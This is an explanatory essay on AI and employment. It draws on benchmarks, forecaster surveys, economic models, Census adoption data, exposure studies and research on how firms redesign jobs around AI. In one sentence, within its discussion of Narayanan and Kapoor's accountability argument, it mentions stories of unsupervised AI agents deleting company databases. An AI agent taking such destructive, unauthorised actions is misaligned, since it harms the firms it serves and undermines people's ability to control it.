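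### Can AI complete a whole project?

Tests of complete pieces of work would be the best evidence of how close AI has come. GDPval, on which GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83 per cent of comparisons, is partly such a test. But each of its seven-hour tasks comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the judges assess a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The model doesn't have to find out what the client wants or adapt when the client changes her mind.

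Success is also less likely on a whole project than on each separate piece. If a project needed four such pieces, and each had an independent 83 per cent chance of being as good as the professional's, all four would be as good less than half of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects included animation, architectural design and video games, and had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent succeeded if reviewers thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Many of the failed attempts produced incomplete or unusable files.

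The agents in that first round are now more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since, so 2.5 per cent is a baseline and doesn't show what current agents can do. Much of the gap between the two tests comes from the length of the projects and the kind of work, since a model can check a spreadsheet more easily than an animation. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is between the two tests' results and twice the share in March.

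An employer may not need AI to succeed every time if a person can quickly spot the failures. Neither test measures how long it takes to find the wrong results, which may matter as much for employment as the success rate.

Forecasters outside the AI companies expect the final stage to take decades to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

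Those dates are some twenty years after the end of Amodei's range, but they concern a much harder milestone. To reach it, AI has to outperform the best tenth of professionals even in the occupation where that takes longest. Average workers in many other occupations could lose their jobs long before then. The panel's answers are still evidence against the idea that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, and Amodei's argument for lasting unemployment relies heavily on that idea.

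### Will there always be new tasks?

Even if AI takes over every task in today's jobs, people may by then be working in new ones. Tawil notes that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, relies on this history. "Every single job will change, and there'll be a whole bunch of new jobs", he said in a talk that Fortune (2026) reported.

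Huang also said in 2025 that "no AI can replace 100% of a job", though he allowed that AI could often replace 80 per cent, according to Quartz's *Nvidia’s CEO says AI won’t take your job*. He made a more careful argument in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025), accepting that Amodei would be right if people had no new ideas and the work they do now were all the work anyone would ever need.

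But AI may do the new tasks too. New work creates demand for labour only if people have an advantage in it. They almost automatically had that advantage over past machines, because a loom, for example, could not learn to keep a mill's accounts. Amodei argues that AI is different because it reproduces a broad range of human thinking and improves quickly at whatever it does badly. It could move into a new kind of work about as fast as displaced workers could train for it. It might also supply some of the new ideas Huang is counting on.

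How much employment new tasks support depends on how long people do them before AI automates them. Suppose that new kinds of work equal to 2 per cent of all jobs appear each year. If people do each kind for 30 years, new work eventually supports 60 per cent of employment. If AI automates each kind after five years, new work supports only 10 per cent.

There can also be too few new tasks to make up for the jobs lost. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one person to oversee them. Overseeing kiosks is a new task, but the shop has three fewer jobs. Amodei points out that teams of a few people have used AI to build businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. These are the sort of new businesses that Huang expects, but they employ very few people.

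Tawil expects therapists, judges, construction workers and restaurant staff to be safe from AI for the immediate future, because of the limits of robots, the law or customers' preference for a person. Altman's return to his own inbox is a small example of that preference. A redundant analyst may not be able to become a therapist or an electrician, however, and if many people tried, pay in those jobs would probably fall.

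### What economic models predict if AI can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, formalizes the disagreement about new tasks. Anthropic cites it in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026). The paper ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines take over progressively more complex ones. If human tasks can be complex without limit, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task people can, and wages collapse.

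Wages can also fall before machines can do every task. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay, while investment in new machines and buildings raises the value of their work. Wages fall if automation is faster than investment. Pausing or slowing automation could therefore help workers in this model without changing the final outcome.

On this view, new tasks protect workers only if they are too complex for AI, no matter how many there are. Nobody has measured whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, but anyone who thinks a large enough computer could do whatever a brain does should expect one.

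After full automation, an hour of work is worth only the cost of the computing it replaces, so a paralegal whose work AI could do for $20 an hour could earn no more than that. Models of this kind usually assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, so full automation leads to low pay instead of unemployment. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment requires the further assumption that wages adjust too slowly or that people are unwilling or unable to take the jobs on offer.

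*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how an economy might come to automate every task. AI needs data to learn a task, and ordinary business produces that data as a by-product. The data improves machines at tasks they already do, helps them take on new ones, and can carry over from one task to another. Depending on the conditions, automation either stops part-way or eventually covers every task. If it covers every task, the economy can grow explosively once the model includes investment in capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

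Even then, the last tasks are automated slowly. The share of tasks that people do shrinks according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. In a simple version, people might do 40 per cent of tasks after ten years, 20 per cent after twenty, 10 per cent after forty and 5 per cent only after eighty. Particular occupations can still lose jobs suddenly while the economy as a whole changes slowly, because a truck driver's last task and a lawyer's last task may be automated decades apart.

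## The view that organisations, more than models, set the pace

An AI model that can do a task has no effect on a firm until someone there decides to use it, checks its work and rearranges what everyone else does. Some researchers think these steps now matter more than what the models can do, and will keep AI from changing employment quickly.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) set out the argument in detail in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They divide knowledge work into three layers. Deciding means working out what the problem is and specifying what to build. Executing means designing and making it, which in software includes writing the code. Delivering means testing the product, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and answering for it if it fails. People go back and forth between the layers and need to understand both the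 product and the business throughout.

So far AI has mainly sped up the execution of work, such as writing code. Coding was often a modest part of a developer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper in which estimates of coding's share of developers' time ranged from 9 to 61 per cent. A developer who spends 30 per cent of the week writing code can save at most that 30 per cent, even if AI writes all the code instantly.

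Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to eliminate human decision-making, because people will move on to other decisions. If AI can design a good checkout page for any online shop, for example, having one no longer gives a shop an advantage, so its staff turn to harder questions, such as which customers to pursue. Software also keeps getting more complex, so they see no limit to this process.

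Their case for the delivering layer is about accountability. AI is still too unreliable for a team to release important software that nobody has tested or understood. Even if AI becomes reliable enough, they argue, societies can use law, norms and policy to keep people answerable for the result. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. A slide by Narayanan that Fortune (2026) described in July goes further and shows the outer layers growing as the middle one shrinks.

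The argument about decisions holds only if people stay better than AI at making the decisions that come next. If AI also became better at judging which customers to pursue, harder decisions would not protect anyone's job. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model similarly keep rising only if human tasks can become complex without limit.

Accountability is a choice, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves, and a firm that checks less has lower costs. They reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases spread because such carelessness is still unusual, though they concede that there is no good data on it. The crane comparison can also support the case for job losses, since one operator lifts what many labourers used to carry.

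### Why software is the test case

Narayanan and Kapoor chose software because AI is most capable there, firms have adopted it exceptionally fast and there are few legal barriers. Almost anyone can publish an app without the kind of licence that lawyers need to practise. If AI hasn't caused mass layoffs among software engineers, they reason, most other professions should be even better protected. They dismiss several well-known layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing.

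The same economists found that AI had slowed employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year. Over five years, that would leave employment about 14 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, which is far from mass layoffs but not negligible.

Software may also be an easy test in one respect, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to buy much more of it as it gets cheaper. Demand for more regulated work, such as preparing tax returns, may not grow in the same way.

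The three layers help explain an older trend. For more than two decades the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted programmers, who mainly execute, separately from software engineers, who do more of the deciding and delivering. The programming occupation has been shrinking and pays much less than software engineering. People whose whole job is execution, the middle layer, therefore have little reason to be reassured by the argument.

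### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

A technology can be powerful even when its results come slowly. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, which kept turning even when only a few were in use. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

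In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how factories took decades to switch to electric power. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast in the 1920s. A firm that gives its staff chatbots but keeps the same departments, meetings and approvals is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn the old drive shaft.

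*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why official statistics can make such a period look worse than it is. A general purpose technology changes production across much of the economy, but to benefit from it, firms have to invest in things that national accounts measure badly, such as new procedures and skills.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. It buys AI tools, and ten of the workers spend a year organising its data, training their colleagues and redesigning how the work is done. The firm sells only 90 units that year, so measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent. The ten workers have built something valuable, but the statistics don't count it as investment.

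The next year all 100 return to their usual work, and the new procedures let each of them produce 1.2 units. Measured output per worker rises from 0.9 to 1.2, or by a third, although the improvement on the old way of working is only 20 per cent. Measured productivity first understates progress and then overstates it, and on a graph the dip and the climb look like a J. The dip lasts while firms invest in this unmeasured capital at a higher rate than in other kinds, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*

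Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to computers. When they counted the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level. (Productivity here means output relative to labour and capital together.)

The J-curve doesn't predict what happens to employment. The firm in the example needs all 100 workers during the redesign. Afterwards it can sell 120 units with the same staff, or 100 units with about 83 people. If AI follows this pattern, stable employment during the early years is weak evidence of what employment will be later.

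It is also hard to tell early on whether a technology is following a J-curve or is simply disappointing. Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the upturn has begun. In a *Financial Times* essay summarised by SmarterX, he pointed to US productivity growth of 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. But one good year can have many causes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that about nine in ten executives surveyed reported no effect from AI on productivity at their own firms.

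### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau has the most representative figures. For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, it samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each to respond every twelve weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces how the question on AI has changed. From November 2025 the Bureau asked about the two weeks before each survey: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?"

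In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent of businesses said yes, up from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025. The figures are from Kent Applied's tabulation of the Census data, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Since that survey, an executive order has led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name doesn't seem to have changed the answers much. In the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0 per cent said yes.

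Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because, until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use on that wording rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The wider wording then raised the figure to about 18 per cent within weeks.

A count of firms also gives a five-person shop the same weight as a bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but the share rose to 32 per cent when they weighted firms by employment. Only about one business in ten responded to the survey that winter, so the answers may not be fully representative.

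Other sources give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with one that asks individuals about their own use at work. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half, but its data come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure for Ramp's sample.

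| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | Late September 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more employees (Willison) | Average of six surveys to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Individuals who used generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's sample that paid for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 | 55.9% |
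| Firms in four countries whose executives said they used AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |

All of these figures count any use of AI by firms or people, and much of that use is shallow. Among the AI-using firms in the Census survey, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with tasks. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

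### What AI could do, and what people use it for

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory measured the gap between potential and actual use of AI for each task. They combined the tasks of about 800 occupations in O\*NET with the 2023 exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, then used Anthropic's records to find which exposed tasks people were doing with Claude at work. A task counts in full if AI does it on its own and for half if AI assists a person. An occupation's score, which they call observed exposure, is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

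In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the work, but observed exposure was only 33 per cent. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 per cent. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry workers scored 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, were in occupations that scored zero.

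Part of the gap comes from the scoring. If people in an occupation used Claude for every task, but always as an assistant, the occupation would score only 50 per cent. A score of 33 per cent could therefore mean that people use Claude for anything from a third to two-thirds of the work. The measure also excludes ChatGPT and other rivals. The gap could also be understated, because the 2023 scores leave out what models have become able to do since. The gap is probably real in most occupations, but its size is very uncertain.

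Massenkoff and McCrory then looked for effects on unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who scored zero for exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 per cent, but it could easily have missed a change of less than a point.

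They found a possible effect on people aged 22 to 25. About 2 per cent of them started a job in a less exposed occupation each month, and that rate held steady, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, this second rate was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though the drop is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

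Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations didn't rise, but that measure could miss some effects of slower hiring. People looking for their first job often have no occupation recorded in the survey, and others may have returned to education or stayed in their existing jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect firms to respond by slowing hiring. Dismissing people costs money and loses their knowledge, whereas a firm can shrink to the same size in a few years by not replacing people who leave.

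### Which barriers could better AI remove?

Progress in AI could remove some of the reasons that firms are slow to adopt it, most obviously its unreliability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers volunteered, in which only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved work. The volunteers may not be typical, but AI becomes cheaper to use whenever less of its work has to be discarded.

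Connecting AI to a firm's own data and software should also get easier. This integration matters a great deal because many tasks are exposed to AI only if someone builds extra software around the model. The Next Web interprets official British survey data as showing that fear holds firms back less than a lack of the internal data they need to act with confidence. AI can help sort out poor records, but someone in the firm has to know which records are right.

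Price seems less important, at least for simple uses. The North Carolina Department of Commerce looked at Census data on businesses in the state that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and only about 7 per cent gave cost as a reason. In the first wave of the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, firms rated high costs the second most significant barrier, so price may matter more once a firm seriously considers adopting AI.

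Liability and regulation depend less on what models can do. According to the 2023 scores, a language model could at least halve the time it takes to authorise drug refills and send prescription details to pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw no one using Claude for this. They mention legal constraints and the need for human checks as general reasons for such gaps, but don't establish which applied here.

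Firms use AI even in heavily regulated industries. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in finance and insurance at 33.9 per cent in May 2026, compared with about 14 per cent in retail, which is much less regulated. Use in health care and social assistance was also above the national rate in the autumn. Regulation probably limits which tasks these firms let AI do alone. For example, a hospital can use AI to draft letters long before it is allowed to use AI to prescribe.

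Firms may trust AI more as models improve, but they also have to trust the company that handles their data. About 22 per cent of the North Carolina businesses with no plans for AI cited privacy or security, and as many cited a lack of knowledge about AI. In the British research, firms with ethical concerns considered them the most significant barrier, ahead of cost and unclear regulation. A more capable model would not necessarily reassure these firms and might worry them more.

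Management habits are the hardest of these barriers to measure, since few managers would name them in a survey. In North Carolina, about 63 per cent of businesses without plans for AI said it was not applicable to what they did, the most common reason given. A lack of identified need was also among the two most common reasons in Britain. Such an answer could be correct for a small roofing company, but it could also come from a manager who tried a chatbot once in 2023, or who can't imagine the work organised differently. Better AI would change the roofing company's answer if it could do more of the work, but the other manager might need a competitor to show what is possible.

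### Could AI shorten the delay?

AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, clean up the data, draft new procedures and train the staff. Electric motors could not do the equivalent work of redesigning factories. If installing a technology is knowledge work, AI should therefore spread faster than earlier technologies did.

Some signs of this appear in software. In McKinsey's annual survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but it stayed at 22 per cent among organisations with revenue below $1 billion, so better models haven't made adoption easy for everyone. AI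 developers also employ staff to install their models at customers' sites, so installation still seems to require people.

New firms may matter more because they have no old procedures to replace. A start-up can have agents handle its invoices and two people check them from its first day. During electrification, new factories were often the first to adopt the new layouts, since owners of older ones had buildings and equipment still worth using. Yotzov and colleagues likewise found higher AI use at younger firms.

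If customers then move to the start-up, the established firm cuts jobs even though it never reorganised. Something similar has happened at Chegg, which sold homework help, and at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that both laid off workers after AI reduced demand for their products, but they treat this as a different kind of loss from AI replacing engineers. The distinction hardly matters to the workers, and these layoffs suggest that being slow to reorganise does not reliably protect a firm's employees.

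This reply is strongest for services that customers can easily buy elsewhere. A new accounting firm still needs qualified people to sign audits, and a new hospital takes years to build. Even in software, customers may be slow to trust an unknown supplier with their data. AI could shorten the delay a great deal in some industries and hardly at all in others.

### How to tell whether the delay is ending

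The simplest figure to follow is the share of American businesses using AI, which rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month between November 2025 and early October 2026. At that pace, half would be using it by late 2029. A clear acceleration would be evidence that adoption is getting easier.

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have also become more accurate. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared how many businesses expected to use AI with how many were using it six months later. In 2023 businesses expected use to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

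How deeply firms use AI would be more informative than how many people use it. If organisations are catching up, firms should use AI in more functions and leave more tasks to it entirely, and observed exposure should move closer to what models can do. The effect on jobs should also appear first at the firms that have reorganised most. In an early sign of this, Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Once they accounted for these two factors, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts.

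Only 2 per cent of firms reported any reduction, and those that reorganised may differ from the others in many ways. But if the same pattern held as many more firms reorganised, the main reason for stable employment today would be that so few have done so. If employment instead held up even at firms that had rebuilt their work around AI, the better explanation would be that the remaining tasks still need people.

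## How firms redraw jobs when AI takes over some tasks

A firm that reorganises around AI can cut a job, or keep it and change its tasks. Changes to tasks mattered a great deal with earlier technology. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, studied the text of American job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 and found that changes in tasks within occupations explained at least as much of the decline in routine work as the movement of employment between occupations.

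### Which part of the job the machine takes

Workers who keep their jobs may still lose from the way those jobs change. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks, who used to spend much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, with stock and inventory clerks, who compiled inventories and worked out prices. Computers took over much of this routine work in both occupations, but pay and employment then moved in opposite directions.

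| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute this to the tasks that computers left to workers. Computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, so the clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that required training. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work and were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing goods, which takes much less training.

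In the model, workers must be able to do all of an occupation's remaining tasks, so the hardest task determines who qualifies. Fewer people therefore qualified as accounting clerks, which raised pay and reduced employment. More people qualified as inventory clerks, with the opposite effects. A change in demand would normally move pay and employment in the same direction, because firms that want more clerks have to offer more money.

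Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They treated rare words specific to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as signs that a task required expertise. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, while the opposite tended to happen in those that lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank.

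Another possible explanation for the accounting clerks' lost jobs, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge, is that employers needed fewer clerks once each could keep more accounts. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for the work grows by a larger percentage than its price falls. The inventory clerks are better evidence for the theory, because their number nearly tripled while their pay fell.

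### Why the order of the steps matters

Autor and Thompson take as given which tasks belong to which job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, models how firms decide this. It treats work as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps one at a time, with the data scientist checking each result. It could also do all three in a single run, which the paper calls a chain, and the data scientist would check only the report.

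Chains are worthwhile only once AI is fairly reliable, because one mistake can spoil the whole chain. Suppose AI has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, and each attempt, whether at one step or the whole chain, takes ten minutes of the data scientist's time to request and check. Checking the three steps separately takes about 33 minutes on average, including repeats. The chain takes about 14 minutes, because it succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If AI were right only half of the time, separate checks would take 60 minutes and the chain 80.

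An AI chain can also include a step that a person would do better. Giving that step back to the person would split the chain and add another check, which may outweigh the person's advantage.

Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore gain very different amounts from AI. Suppose a lecturer and a tutor each have a job of ten steps that take five minutes each by hand, and AI can reliably do five of them. The lecturer's five come one after another, as she researches a topic, thinks of examples and drafts slides. The tutor's five are scattered between exchanges with a student. Both jobs are 50 per cent exposed, but the lecturer can have AI do all five steps in one run, while the tutor has to make five separate requests.

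| Time to request and check AI's work | Lecturer's total | Tutor's total |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 minute per request | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 minutes per request | 29 minutes | 45 minutes |

The order of the steps makes little difference when checking is quick. But if checking a step takes nearly as long as doing it by hand, AI still saves the lecturer 21 minutes and the tutor only five.

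### When a firm merges two jobs

In the same model, handing work from one employee to another takes time, which affects how many jobs the firm divides the work into. Suppose a project needs four hours of simple work at $20 an hour and then two hours of expert work at $40. Handing it over takes the first worker another five hours, so the project costs $260 with two workers. A single worker would need both skills and, in this model, would earn the two wages added together, or $60 an hour. Six hours of that worker's time would cost $360, so the firm keeps two jobs.

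Now suppose that, with AI, each part takes two hours and requires only the skill of a $20-an-hour worker. Two workers would cost $180, because the handover still adds five hours of paid work. One worker with both skills, paid $40 an hour, could do everything for $160, so the firm merges the jobs. The new job is broader than either old one, and each project takes four hours of paid work instead of eleven. A firm that redraws jobs this way therefore also needs fewer people, unless it takes on nearly three times as many projects.

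The case for merging jobs depends on AI not changing the cost of handing work from one person to another. AI may lower that cost, as Demirer and colleagues note, and firms would then have more reason to keep jobs specialised.

### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on 872 American occupations. They combined the tasks in O\*NET with the 2023 exposure ratings and with Anthropic's records of which tasks people did with Claude. O\*NET doesn't give the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to arrange each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence.

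The first prediction was that tasks done with AI would be next to each other, and the data supported it. Runs of these tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random.

The second prediction was that people would use AI less in occupations whose exposed tasks were scattered. Sales engineers, history teachers and supervisors of firefighters each had 25 tasks, 32 per cent of them exposed, but AI did more of the tasks in those of the three occupations where the exposed tasks were closer together. Across all occupations with similar exposure, a ten-point increase in scatter, measured on a 100-point scale, was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. The link was not statistically significant when the scale counted only tasks that a plain chatbot could speed up.

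The third prediction was that people would be more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI for each adjacent task that was also done with AI. The difference shrank to 4 or 5 points when the researchers compared tasks within the same detailed type of activity. In that narrower comparison, AI use two tasks away made no clear difference.

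These results fit the model, but the evidence is indirect. A language model may put similar tasks next to each other, and AI is likely to be good at both or bad at both, whether or not it does them in a chain. The usage records don't show whether AI passed its output from one task to the next. An average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs contained only one task, so long chains were rare. Anthropic published these records in 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at completing many steps alone.

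### Different jobs, or the same jobs rewritten?

The most direct evidence on whether firms are changing the tasks in jobs comes from job adverts. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.37 million American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, out of more than 188 million in the database of Lightcast, a labour-market data company. One language model listed the tasks in each advert, and a second rated how exposed those tasks were to AI, using much the same rules as Eloundou and colleagues. Because each advert has its own exposure score, an occupation's score can change as employers rewrite the job.

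Average exposure to AI can fall because employers advertise fewer of the most exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of all adverts are for copywriters, with an exposure score of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, copywriters make up only 40 per cent of adverts, and removing exposed tasks has lowered their score to 0.7, so the average is 0.4. The change in the mix of adverts alone would have lowered the average by 0.06, and removing tasks alone by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.10 instead of 0.11, because the tasks are removed from a smaller share of adverts.

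Wang and colleagues did this calculation for groups of job adverts with the same occupation, industry and seniority, comparing each quarter with 2021. From the third quarter of 2023, both kinds of change reduced exposure.

| Adverts | Shift in hiring between jobs | Redesign within jobs | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
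| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the movement since then, with rises and falls both counted as positive. "Intermediate" includes every advert that doesn't clearly state a level, which is 87 per cent of the sample, so it largely determines the overall result.

For senior posts, most of the change came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs. For junior posts, the interaction between the number of adverts for a job and the tasks in it was unusually large, because employers often changed both at once. In some groups they advertised a larger number of junior jobs and made the work less exposed to AI, and in others they did the reverse. A young graduate may therefore find fewer openings in some occupations and different work in the openings that remain.

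AI is unlikely to have caused all of this. Senior hiring began to shift away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and average exposure across all adverts also peaked early that year. Interest rates were rising at the time, and many exposed jobs are in industries sensitive to them, such as finance and information. When Wang and colleagues looked only at changes within industries, the shift in hiring was smaller and the redesign effect was about the same.

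The timing of the redesign fits AI better, since there was close to none until the third quarter of 2023, when AI products for large companies were becoming available. But adverts only describe jobs, so some employers may have changed the wording without changing the work, perhaps because they had started using AI to write the adverts.

The overall change was also small, with average exposure falling from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Because this is an average, it wouldn't change if employers halved their hiring for every job.

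### How clients put freelance projects together

Freelance work may change sooner than regular jobs, because a client can choose a new combination of tasks for every project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares the work clients request on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, with what people use ChatGPT to do. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject.

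Some clients seem to have replaced freelancers with ChatGPT. Upwork posts for content writing, one of ChatGPT's most common uses, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. If clients were simply replacing freelancers, categories of work that are relatively common in ChatGPT would lose share on Upwork, and the others would gain share. This was true of 43 of the 63 categories, while the other 20 moved in the opposite direction.

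Chin and colleagues also looked at posts in which clients ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI's output. These posts included slightly more tasks than others, an average of 3.35 against 3.19, and combined them in more unusual ways. On average, 8.4 per cent of the task pairs in an AI-related post had been rare before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other posts. In nearly all of the rare pairs, each task had been common enough on its own. For example, a client might now ask one person to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

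The AI-related projects were larger too. For the same type of work in the same month, their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than those of other projects. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but the advertised hourly rate was only about 1.5 per cent higher.

These comparisons don't show that AI made any project larger. Clients who want a chatbot connected to their own systems may always have had bigger projects than clients who want a logo. Some of the combinations also count as unusual only because few clients asked for AI alongside other work before generative AI became popular. There is fairly strong evidence that clients are combining tasks differently, but much weaker evidence that freelancers as a group have more work.

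Employees may also be taking on a wider range of tasks. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI report, which found that 43.5 per cent of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A marketer who writes a short program with ChatGPT, for example, has started to change her job before her employer changes the job description. It is less clear whether a programmer would otherwise have done that work, or whether nobody would have done it without AI.

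### Who gains when the tasks change

Freund and Mann used their model of workers with different skills to estimate who would gain or lose if language models automated the tasks most exposed to them. They sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 types and estimated how much time workers in each occupation spend on each type. A single type takes up more than half of workers' time in only 2 per cent of occupations, so automating one type usually leaves most of the job in place.

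They inferred people's skills from a long-running survey of Americans' careers. Software engineers code, for example, while economists both code and write. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then helps show how well they write.

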